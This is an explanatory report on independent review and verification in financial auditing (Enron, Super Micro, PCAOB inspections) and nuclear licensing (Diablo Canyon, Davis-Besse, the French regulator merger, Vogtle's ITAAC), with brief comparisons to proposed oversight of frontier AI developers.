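The filing must cover any adverse, disclaimed or qualified opinions, and any disagreements serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned them in its report had they not been resolved. SEC staff have explained that the period covered runs from the start of the last two financial years to the day the auditor left. The company must also disclose certain other events, such as the auditor telling it that management's statements are no longer reliable.

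The former auditor has a chance to contradict the company's account. The law firm Perkins Coie says the company must show the auditor its disclosure no later than the day it files the disclosure, and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. The company files the letter immediately or within ten business days. If the auditor declines to write one, SEC staff say the company should disclose that too. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, a Section 10A report does not replace the letter. These disclosures make it harder for a company to quietly replace its auditor in search of a more lenient opinion.

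Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, on October 24, 2024, writing that it could no longer rely on statements from management and the audit committee. The company disclosed the resignation four business days later, on October 30, and its shares lost about a third of their value that day. A committee appointed by the board later reported no evidence of misconduct. In February 2025 a new auditor, BDO, gave a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the controls. The resignation was a strong signal to investors that the auditor no longer trusted management, but it did not establish that the figures were wrong.

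### How often going-concern warnings are right

Going-concern warnings are the easiest audit verdicts to compare with later events. Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reviewed the American research in 2013 and found that roughly 40% to 50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report. Of all the companies that received a warning, 80% to 90% did not go bankrupt in the following year.

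At the middle of both ranges, auditors would have warned about 55 of every 100 companies that went bankrupt, and about some 310 others that survived the year (55 ÷ 0.15, less the 55 that failed). Around 1% of listed companies go bankrupt in an ordinary year, compared with 15% of those with a warning, so a company with a warning is perhaps fifteen times as likely to fail as a typical one. Investors can often see that such a company is in trouble without the auditor's help, however.

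Calling the 310 survivors false alarms is also too harsh. "Substantial doubt" is not a prediction of bankruptcy, and some companies survive because the warning pushes them to raise money or find a buyer. A warning can also cause the failure it warns of, if lenders react by withdrawing credit. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the warning, so the counts are an imprecise measure of the auditors' judgment.

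The missed bankruptcies are harder to excuse, though some companies fail because of events after the audit. Auditors examine a company once a year, so their opinion can be many months old when the company collapses.

### Enron's clean opinions

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, signed a clean opinion on Enron's accounts on February 23, 2001, with no going-concern warning. That November, Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, removing $586 million of reported profit. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

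Enron had hidden debts in separate entities. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if outsiders controlled it and independent investors had put up at least 3% of its capital. The rest could be debt. An entity called Chewco appeared to meet the 3% requirement, but a side agreement committed $6.6 million in cash as security for part of the supposedly independent money. Because of that agreement, Chewco failed the test and its debts belonged in Enron's accounts. Joseph Berardino, chief executive of Enron's auditor, Andersen, told Congress that Enron had not shown the agreement to the auditors.

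An audit gives limited protection against managers who conceal documents, because auditors can test only the evidence they find. An auditor applying GAAP also could not object to the 3% rule itself. If Chewco's investors had actually put up the money, Enron could have kept the rest of the debt off its balance sheet and still deserved a clean opinion on that point. The opinion covers whether the accounts follow the standard, so misleading accounts can pass if the standard is weak.

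But Andersen also made mistakes that the standard should have prevented. Berardino admitted that the firm had misjudged another entity. In 1997 Andersen proposed corrections of $51 million, and Enron refused to make them. Andersen let the matter go as immaterial because it compared the corrections with what it considered normal earnings, not with Enron's reported profit that year, which was only $105 million. This shows the weakness in the retailer example, where the rule attaches heavy consequences to a material error but the auditor decides what counts as material.

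Andersen's partners had also met on February 5, 2001, to discuss the risks of Enron's accounting and whether to keep the company as a client. They kept it, and eighteen days later issued a clean opinion that did not reveal the discussion to investors. Auditors of most listed companies must now describe critical audit matters, the issues that required especially difficult judgments, even in a clean report. Such a description might have drawn attention to Enron's entities, but only if Andersen had written it candidly.

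Section 10A had little effect in Enron's case. Andersen notified the company's audit committee of possible illegal acts in early November 2001, after the SEC had begun investigating and a month before the bankruptcy. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and required audits of internal controls.

Andersen collapsed that year after it was convicted of obstructing the SEC's investigation, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. Its other clients could no longer get it to reissue its earlier audit reports, so the SEC had to add a special provision for them to its accounting regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Shutting down a tester can harm companies that did nothing wrong, especially when only a handful of firms can do the work.

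### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. It can also revoke a firm's registration. The SEC treats accounts audited by an unregistered firm as unaudited, and after a revocation another firm must generally re-audit a client's past accounts before the client can use them in new filings. Clients therefore have their own reasons to avoid a firm that is likely to lose its registration.

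Inspectors re-examine selected audits and publish the serious deficiencies, those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts themselves may still be correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, give the results for the six largest firms:

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
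|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

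The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for twelve years, doubts that the audits improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000 and estimates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%.

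Firms can challenge findings in a draft inspection report before publication, and Kramer suspects, on indirect evidence, that the PCAOB's board removed some at their request. The reports on the four firms all carried the same date in 2025, but the reports the PCAOB published in 2026 carried three different dates spread over nine weeks. The board had issued a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but it did not do so in 2026. Ernst & Young's rate fell most, and the PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC had said whether these officials recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

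Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation, and some evidence points the other way. Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The smaller firms also improved, and preliminary findings in 2025 pointed to better results before the new chairman took office in February 2026. Kramer's calculation rules out luck, but it does not show whether the cause was better audits, gentler inspections or a less risky selection of audits. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would show whether the board dropped findings, but the law keeps the drafts confidential. The firms may show the drafts to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer urges the committees to ask for them.

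The PCAOB is also weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the provision failed in the Senate. The SEC later replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chairman's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. For 2027 the PCAOB has approved a budget of $350 million, about an eighth less than in 2025, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

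The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). The five-year strategy would concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm, which could leave poor audits unpunished when nobody has yet lost money. In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Not every change reduces supervision, since Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027.

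Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They hope it could keep pace with the private sector. The SEC approves the PCAOB's standards, but it also appoints the board and controls the budget, and it used both of these latter powers after the change of administration in 2025. An AI version would be open to the same pressure unless its founders made its funding and appointments harder to change.

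## Independent review and design verification in nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators have to check samples of a reactor's design, much as auditors test samples of a company's records, because no agency could repeat every calculation behind a power plant. In the United States, several groups review a design in turn, and each relies on the earlier ones to have caught the smaller mistakes.

### From the designer's colleagues to the Commission

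Engineers inside the company that holds or has applied for a reactor licence do the most detailed checking. The company must follow the quality controls in *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, part of the NRC's main licensing regulation. It can verify a design by holding a design review, repeating the calculation by another or simpler method, or running tests. The checkers must not have done the original design, but they "may be from the same organization", so checkers and designers can both work for the company that wants the licence.

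NRC staff then review the application and publish a safety evaluation. The application also goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside engineers and scientists appointed by the Commission. The Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to advise on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The Act also requires the committee to report, on the public record, on each application to build or run a power reactor. The NRC cannot license a power reactor without this report, whereas the FDA can approve a drug without consulting a panel.

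The five commissioners, whom the president appoints, make the final decision and do not have to follow the committee's advice. If a plant has a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, the NRC must also confirm a list of inspections and tests before the plant can start.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body whose safety standards many countries build into their own rules, expects safety assessments to be checked twice. Under its general requirements for safety assessment, an operator must have the assessment independently verified by qualified people who did not carry it out before sending it to the regulator. The regulator must then verify the assessment for itself.

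### Diablo Canyon's mirror image

In 1981 a basic error got past all the American checks. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had built two reactors at Diablo Canyon on the California coast, the second a mirror image of the first. On September 22, after the reactor safeguards committee had reported on the plant four times, the NRC gave PG&E a licence to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5% of full power.

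Six days later PG&E told the NRC that it had found a mistake while answering a request for information. Someone had used a drawing of Unit 2 in the earthquake analysis of Unit 1, so the analysis of equipment and pipes in part of the reactor building used the wrong layout. PG&E postponed loading the fuel, rechecked other parts of the seismic design, and found more errors.

NRC staff had extensively reviewed PG&E's design criteria, models and methods and judged them reasonable. The NRC (1982) told Congressman Leon Panetta that the errors arose when data went into the calculations, a step staff had not explicitly reviewed. PG&E's own checkers were responsible for catching such errors, and inspectors who visited the company in October found serious weaknesses in that checking. PG&E had exchanged design information informally with its seismic consultant, URS/Blume, and had not imposed Appendix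 B controls on such contractors until late 1977 or early 1978.

On November 19 the Commission suspended the licence. Under the NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981), PG&E had to obtain an independent verification of the earthquake-related design work that contractors had done before June 1978. The reviewers would examine each contractor's quality controls, map every point where design information changed hands, and repeat a sample of the calculations. They also had to write down in advance how they would enlarge the sample if they found problems. PG&E could not load fuel until the NRC was satisfied with the results.

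PG&E proposed and paid the reviewers, but the NRC had to approve both the companies and their plan. The Governor of California and the Joint Intervenors, the groups contesting the licence, had 15 days to comment before the NRC gave its approval.

Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the verification but dissented. He saw minimal risk and no reason to suspend the licence without a hearing, because the reactor contained no fuel and PG&E had promised in writing not to load any without the staff's agreement. He also objected to inviting comments from PG&E's adversaries, which he called "an abnegation" of the Commission's duty to judge independently. His first objection has some force, since the suspension added little immediate protection. The second is weaker, because PG&E was choosing the candidates and the Commission still made the decision after hearing from PG&E's opponents.

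### The drafts that PG&E saw first

Before the order, at the end of September, PG&E had hired Robert Cloud, a consulting engineer, to look for other errors in the seismic design. At a meeting on November 3, NRC officials asked when they would see Cloud's report and how PG&E would preserve his independence. PG&E's outside lawyer, Bruce Norton, replied that the report did not exist yet and offered to let the NRC have it before the company did.

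In fact Cloud's firm had given PG&E drafts on October 21 and October 26, and PG&E's engineers had sent back comments. The NRC learned of this only because two congressmen passed on what they had heard, first Morris Udall in late November and then Panetta in December.

Investigators took sworn testimony from 25 people. According to the NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982), six PG&E employees at the meeting had known about the drafts, but Norton had not. Two of the six had recognised the answers as misleading and had not told the NRC. Some comments on the drafts would have made the reports less critical of PG&E if Cloud's firm had accepted them. One of the engineers who wrote comments said he had objected only to inaccurate criticism. All five Cloud employees who worked on the drafts denied being under pressure. Neither PG&E nor the NRC had told the firm how to handle its findings, so it had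 followed its normal practice of showing drafts to the client.

The NRC cited PG&E for a material false statement, reasoning that its staff would have asked for the drafts and the comments to judge whether the review was independent. Malcolm Furbush, PG&E's general counsel, contested this, writing that independent auditors of every type show drafts to the audited party to get the facts right (Furbush, 1982). He also noted that investigators had compared the comments with the revisions and found only two changes out of several hundred that Cloud's data did not justify. Cloud's firm disputed the finding on those two.

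That count is good evidence that PG&E's comments did little damage. But the NRC could make the comparison only because it had obtained the marked-up copies, and it would not have known to ask for them without the congressmen. Furbush was right that checking facts with the subject of a review is normal and useful, but nobody outside the two firms could tell a factual correction from a softened criticism.

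The NRC's criteria for choosing the reviewer, which its chairman sent to a Senate subcommittee (Palladino, 1982), gave two options. The reviewer could keep an auditable record of every comment on a draft, every change that followed and the reason for it, or it could issue only a final report with no prior comment from PG&E. The NRC would send the report to all the parties. People who suspect that the PCAOB has softened its inspection reports on audit firms have no such record of comments and changes to check.

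The same criteria put competence ahead of independence. A reviewer could not have worked on the parts of Diablo Canyon that it would be checking. The NRC would also consider whether PG&E had hired the firm for similar work, and whether any individual had worked for PG&E, owned much of its stock or had relatives working there. In *Diablo Canyon Unit 1, Seismic Verification*, NRC branch chief Skjei (1981) concluded that PG&E had not demonstrated the independence of either Cloud's firm or Teledyne Engineering Services, another candidate. In April 1982 the Commission nevertheless approved a plan that put Teledyne in charge, with Cloud's firm as the subcontractor for seismic work. Cloud's firm kept much of the job but now reported to Teledyne instead of PG&E.

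Later that year the NRC (1982) set rules for Teledyne's contact with the other parties. Teledyne could ask PG&E for data whenever it needed to. If it gave PG&E substantive information about its findings by letter, it had to copy the Governor and the intervenors, and if it did so by phone, it had to send them a summary. The Governor and the intervenors could also attend meetings on the findings, though Teledyne did not have to wait for them. Teledyne alone decided whether to grant meeting requests from either side. These rules let the reviewer talk to the company as often as it needed to understand the plant, while opponents could follow what passed between them.

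### What the verification achieved

Whenever the reviewers had a question about whether the design met the criteria in its licence application, they opened a numbered file. PG&E then supplied more information, and the reviewers either closed the file or classified the error. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983) gives the classes:

| Class | What the reviewers found | What followed |
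|---|---|---|
| A | The design exceeded a safety criterion or operating limit | A physical change or a new operating procedure |
| B | The design appeared to exceed a criterion or limit | A more realistic calculation or a new test could resolve it |
| C | Engineers had made a mistake, but the design stayed within its limits | No physical change |
| D | The mistake did not affect safety equipment | No physical change (the reviewers never used this class) |

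By the end of June 1983 they had opened 321 files. Many came from misunderstandings or departures from procedure, so the total does not measure how bad the design was. But the classes linked each finding to a remedy, which a committee's vote on a whole drug cannot do.

The work also grew well beyond the original sample. On the day of the suspension, NRC staff had separately told PG&E to verify non-seismic contracts, its internal design work and later contracts before running above 5% power. In 1982, partly because of what the reviewers were finding, PG&E brought in the engineering company Bechtel and rechecked the seismic design of every safety-related part of the plant. Teledyne's team then checked a sample of the recheck. NRC staff had Brookhaven National Laboratory run separate calculations as a benchmark for both.

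Palladino (1983), in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns*, told a House subcommittee that nobody had attempted such an effort on a finished plant before. He also said the Commission had split its coming decision into three, for fuel loading, low-power testing and full-power operation. Before each step, PG&E had to finish the equipment checks and modifications it required.

NRC inspectors examined the reviewers too. They interviewed staff in confidence and read the conflict-of-interest statements and resumes of more than three-quarters of the people involved. Three employees of one subcontractor had worked for Bechtel recently or at length, but the inspectors found no continuing financial interest. In 1983 the intervenors complained that the reviewers had met with PG&E's project team without NRC staff present. The NRC staff concluded that the project team might have presented its views improperly,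 but that the reviewers had not given way. The staff based this conclusion partly on explanations from the two parties.

In March 1983 the NRC expected to decide on fuel loading that month and on full power by June, but it did not restore permission to load fuel until November 8, 1983, almost two years after the suspension. It allowed low-power testing in April 1984. An NRC inspector, Isa Yin, had argued against reinstating the low-power licence, and the agency arranged a peer review of his concerns (Palladino, *Revised Response to Congressman Panetta*, 1984). The Commission authorised full power in August, but a federal appeals court delayed the licence until the end of October. The NRC issued it on November 2 (*Notice of Issuance of Facility Operating License DPR-80*, 1984).

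### Davis-Besse and the order that stayed in draft

Diablo Canyon had not been fueled when the Commission acted, so the delay cost PG&E money but exposed nobody to an operating reactor. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the NRC had to decide about a plant that was already running.

In 2001 operators of reactors similar to the one at Davis-Besse were finding cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could break loose and let cooling water escape. NRC staff prepared an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by December 31 for an inspection. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, replied that it could safely run until it refuelled at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, 2002. This account comes from NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, but the NRC's own *FOIA/PA-2002-0229*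 (2002), an index of documents released on request, confirms that the order existed. It lists a 19-page draft order modifying the licence with immediate effect.

On March 7, after the plant had shut down, FirstEnergy found what GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, called a "pineapple-sized cavity" in the steel lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through the steel down to a thin stainless lining. The NRC (2002) then required FirstEnergy to get the agency's approval before restarting, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

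The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within but has some independence from the commissioners, issued a report in December 2002. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the inspector general found that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about the financial effect on FirstEnergy. The inspector general also thought that the agency had come to demand proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when the legal question was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

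The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, accepted one of the five findings "in part" and called the rest "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He referred to the delay as the staff's decision. The officials who shelved the order and the engineers who had drafted it belonged to the same organisation, and no outside tester had published a verdict that the NRC would have had to answer.

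The cavity partly supports campaigners' claim that the drafters of the order were right, because an inspection in December would have found the damage earlier. But the drafters were worried about cracked nozzles and had not predicted that the lid was corroding. The cavity had also been growing for years, so six more weeks probably made little difference to its size. The stronger criticism concerns how the NRC reached its decision. GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant and had relied on a flawed risk estimate. Even that estimate, which was too low, exceeded the level of risk that the NRC normally accepted.

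### Rejected advice in Britain

Each company that holds a British nuclear site licence must set up a nuclear safety committee to advise it. Under Condition 13 of the licence, the company must tell the regulator if it overrules the committee's advice. The company appoints the members, so the committee is an internal tester, though it includes people from outside.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces the wording of Condition 13 in its guidance for inspectors. Within 14 days of a meeting, the company must send ONR "a full and accurate record" of what the committee discussed, including its advice. ONR can ask for any document that the committee considered. According to ONR, Condition 13(10) requires the company to notify it "as soon as practicable" if the company intends to reject any of the advice, "in whole or in part", and to give its reasons.

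The company must give notice before it rejects the advice, which gives the regulator a chance to intervene. At Davis-Besse, the public learned of the shelved order only after the damage was discovered.

The condition does not stop the company from going ahead or require anyone to publish the reasons, although the regulator has other powers that can stop the company. A company could also avoid a formal rejection by revising its proposal until the committee stopped objecting, which might be the rule's purpose if the revisions are substantive.

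### France merges its assessor with its authority

France used to separate testing from deciding more sharply than either Britain or the United States. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), created in 2001, assessed the technical files. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), an independent authority since 2006, made the decisions. Each had its own management. IRSN also began publishing its opinions, so readers could compare its advice with ASN's decisions.

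On February 8, 2023, the French government announced that it would merge ASN and IRSN, days after a council on nuclear policy had met to discuss reviving the industry. The resulting law is dated May 21, 2024. Since January 1, 2025, a single Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) has held ASN's powers and done almost all of IRSN's work (ASNR, 2026). The merger brought together about 1,600 people from IRSN and 500 from ASN.

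Supporters argued that one body would duplicate less work, pool scarce experts and keep up with the many new reactors France was planning. Parliament stated the law's purpose in its title, which refers to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing described the law more as a means of preventing accidents than as an administrative merger.

Opponents objected to the change in who controls the assessment. The trade union CGT argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whichever body makes a decision must not control the risk assessment that precedes it, and called this an internationally recognised principle in health and environmental matters. A senator raised a formal alert with the national commission on ethics and alerts in public health and the environment, CnDAspe (2023), under a 2013 law that protects independent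 expertise. The High Committee for Transparency on nuclear safety, HCTISN (2023), objected more narrowly that the bill left the terms for publishing the new authority's expert findings entirely to the authority itself, which would also receive the advice.

Both sides could cite foreign practice. The NRC has always employed its own reviewers, so France has moved closer to a common arrangement. But when managers and engineers within such an agency disagree, as they did over Davis-Besse, the engineers' view may never reach anyone outside it.

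The law tries to preserve the old division through the new authority's internal rules. Article 4 of the bill, as the French government (2023) presented it, directed the authority to write rules separating the work of review, expertise and research from its board's decisions. Senators added a requirement to present a draft to OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. The government was unenthusiastic and the National Assembly deleted the requirement, but a joint committee of both chambers restored it. The office then examined the draft, paying particular attention to the separation of expertise from decision and the publication of expert findings. The board adopted the rules on January 21, 2025.

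The authority wrote the rules that bind it, and its board can amend them. In a decision on its organisation in the summer of 2026, ASNR (2026) set out to manage the whole institution in a more integrated way while "rigorously" respecting the distinction between the two processes. Those aims can conflict, for instance when a manager responsible for a licensing timetable also controls the experts' workload. The best protection would be to publish the experts' opinion under their own names before the board decides, so that outsiders could still see when the board departed from it.

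### The American committee shrinks

President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, directed the NRC to cut the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". A president cannot abolish the committee, because Congress established it in the Atomic Energy Act, but its membership can shrink because the Act sets a maximum of fifteen members and no minimum.

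The committee has put the order into practice. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* (2026) reports that the notice for the July 2026 meeting limited the committee's other work to what the Commission directs. The committee used to have more freedom to choose its subjects, but it now depends more on the Commission to refer questions to it, much as the FDA's panels depend on the agency.

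There is a reasonable case for narrower reviews, because the committee meets late in a long process and a panel of part-time experts adds little by going over a familiar design again. Interest in speeding up its work extends beyond the White House. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (2026), from Columbia University, is devoted to the committee's reviews. But Diablo Canyon was a conventional reactor, and its error was in a routine step that nobody would have called novel. The full committee, with its broader scope, had missed that error too.

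Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the timing is wrong. He told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had expanded its membership and expertise to handle applications for new kinds of reactor, and that the order would force it to shed members.

Other changes have affected the NRC's own authority. According to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on the board steering the NRC's reforms, and the agency has new 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. The administration has also given the energy and defence departments a larger role in reviewing reactors. Under guidance signed on December 11, 2025, NRC staff can observe those reviews, ask questions and submit comments, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*,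 but the departments make the decisions.

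## Nuclear acceptance criteria fixed before the tests are run

Diablo Canyon went through an older, two-step licensing process. The NRC granted a construction permit, usually for a preliminary design, and considered the operating licence when the plant was nearly finished. By then the owner had spent most of the money, and the two sides could still disagree over what the owner had to prove about the plant. Under Part 52 of its regulations, the NRC can instead issue a single combined licence to build and run a reactor. The licence lists the checks the finished plant must pass, which the NRC calls "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria", or ITAAC.

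Each row of the list contains a design commitment (something the plant must be or do), the check the owner must carry out, and the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as a pass). The Atomic Energy Act requires criteria that, if met, are "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its licence and the law. Years before there is anything to test, the NRC therefore has to decide what would convince it. Applicants propose much of the wording, but the NRC decides what goes into the licence.

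Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, both Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, were the first to go through the whole process. The NRC licensed them on February 10, 2012, for Southern Nuclear, the site's operator. It soon issued the same kind of licence for two AP1000 reactors in South Carolina, but their owner stopped building them in 2017. The evidence on how ITAAC work in practice therefore comes mainly from the two Vogtle reactors, which share a design and a site.

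### One row, from the licence to the fuel

Vogtle's accumulators are tanks of borated water under gas pressure. If the reactor loses pressure in an accident, they empty into the reactor vessel without pumps. Too much resistance in the connecting pipes would slow the water down, and too little would drain the tanks too soon, so the licence sets a minimum and a maximum resistance.

| Stage | Who acts | Unit 4's accumulators |
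|---|---|---|
| Design commitment | NRC, in the licence | The emergency cooling system supplies water and boron during the accidents that the design covers |
| Test | NRC, in the licence | Part-fill each tank, pressurise it with nitrogen and discharge it with all the valves open |
| Acceptance criterion | NRC, in the licence | Flow resistance between 1.47 and 1.83 × 10⁻⁵ ft/gpm² |
| Result | Southern Nuclear | 1.63 for tank A and 1.72 for tank B |
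| Closure notice | Southern Nuclear | Letter of September 1, 2022 |
| Review | NRC staff | Check of the notice against the licence |
| Finding | NRC | All of Unit 4's criteria met, July 28, 2023 |

Resistance is the pressure loss in feet of water divided by the square of the flow in gallons per minute. Tank A discharged at 2,367 gallons per minute, so a resistance of 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ means a loss of about 91 feet. At the same flow, the two limits correspond to losses of about 82 and 103 feet.

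Southern Nuclear ran the test itself, and Coleman (2022) reported the method to the NRC on the company's behalf in *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.08c.i.02*. Engineers calculated the resistance from how long each tank took to discharge, how much water left it and how much pressure the water lost, then adjusted for measurement error. They also had to show that the flow reached 1,614 gallons per minute, enough to push the check valves fully open. Both tanks exceeded that by a wide margin. The letter listed the test procedure and the results report, both of which were available to NRC inspectors.

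NRC staff reviewed every closure notice. According to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which explains the finding for Unit 3, the reviewer checked that the notice quoted the current licence word for word, that the method was sound and repeatable, and that the result met the whole criterion. The reviewer also confirmed that inspectors had finished any planned visits and closed any findings about that row. This paperwork check could catch a missing test or a result outside the limits, but it could not show that the company had measured correctly.

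Inspectors did that job by checking a sample. The NRC scored most rows by how much assurance an inspection would provide and targeted those above a cut-off, which came to about 37% of Unit 3's list. The company had to send a new notice if later information undermined one it had already sent. Southern Nuclear did this for three rows at Unit 3.

When the last row is complete, the company notifies the NRC. Under section 52.103(g), in the eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, the company may not load fuel or otherwise operate the plant until the Commission finds that the acceptance criteria are met. In 2013 the commissioners delegated this finding to their staff. After the NRC makes the finding, the rows are no longer requirements, and the ordinary rules for a running plant apply.

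### What happened at Vogtle

Unit 3's licence began with 875 rows, 819 from the certified AP1000 design and 56 specific to the site. Southern Nuclear reported on July 29, 2022 that the list was complete, and the NRC's finding took effect on August 3, according to NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3; Operation Under a Combined License* (2022). For Unit 4, the company reported completion on July 20, 2023, and the NRC made its finding on July 28.

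The NRC could act within days because staff had reviewed the notices as they arrived over several years and drafted the final documents in advance. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, count the short wait as a success because Part 52 aimed to keep finished plants from standing idle. They also conclude that the NRC achieved its safety mission and did not unnecessarily delay construction. Both directed NRC offices that oversaw the project, so this is the agency's assessment of its own work.

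Of the 121 findings inspectors recorded at Unit 3, 64 concerned particular criteria, and the NRC gave all 64 its lowest significance rating. The two most serious findings, rated one step higher, were about electrical cables. A reactor has several separate sets of safety cables so that one fire or fault cannot disable them all. In 2021 inspectors found that Southern Nuclear had not kept the required distance between cables, had failed to notice widespread defects in the supports that hold them in an earthquake, and had been slow to correct these problems. The company traced the root cause to project leaders who had not fully applied the quality controls in Appendix B, the same rules that PG&E had been late to impose on its contractors.

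Inspectors closed those two findings in March 2022. In June, the NRC found that cables serving four valves still lacked the required one-inch gap. This finding counted against row 801. Southern Nuclear's *Completion Plan for Uncompleted ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ii.b* quotes that row's design commitment, which is physical separation between the safety cables. The NRC had treated the two earlier findings as breaches of Appendix B without tying them to any row. The ITAAC therefore did not replace the NRC's inspection of everyday work, which also showed the NRC that the company's own checks were failing.

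Every row eventually passed, but that is weak evidence of how well the plant was built the first time, because an owner whose test fails can repair the equipment and retest, or ask the NRC to change the row. The inspection record and the history of changes are more informative than the final tally.

### Who can change the criterion

Southern Nuclear did the testing, but it could not decide whether a result passed. If tank B's resistance had come out at 1.95, the company could not have accepted that as close enough. An NRC reviewer who wanted a larger safety margin also could not insist on 1.60 without changing the licence. Enron's auditors had more discretion, because they could choose which measure of profit to judge the company's errors against.

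A result that narrowly missed a criterion could still require judgment. The coating inside the containment building had to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, and the NRC found one batch at 99.88. Southern Nuclear had to justify using the batch in a written analysis, which NRC staff reviewed. Nist and Lopez-Santiago think this process wasted effort and recommend building a tolerance into such criteria from the start.

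Any larger change required an amendment. Section 52.98(f) of the regulations requires NRC approval to alter, add or delete any term of a combined licence, including the ITAAC. The company files a written request with its reasons, the NRC publishes a notice and normally allows 30 days for public comment, and staff evaluate the safety of the change. The public can then see the old wording, the new wording and the reasons for the change. Developers of frontier AI models can usually revise their own thresholds without anyone's approval.

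By August 2023 the NRC had completed 195 amendment requests for the two Vogtle units, or about one every three weeks since 2012. Many had nothing to do with the ITAAC, and some were trivial, such as edits to a bibliography that the licence covered. More than half also needed an exemption from the certified design. The average review lengthened from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, after which managers set a target of 180 days. Reviews of two simple ITAAC changes later took 46 and 63 days. While it waited, the company could ask whether the NRC would object to it going ahead with a construction change, provided it undid the work if the NRC refused the amendment.

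The biggest change to the ITAAC was that amendments cut Unit 3's list from 875 rows to 398, mostly by merging similar rows and removing duplicates. The cuts are easy to trace. For Unit 4, NRC's *ITAAC Review Status Report* (2023) marks 42 of the 63 rows numbered 102 to 164 as deleted and lists the amendment that deleted each one.

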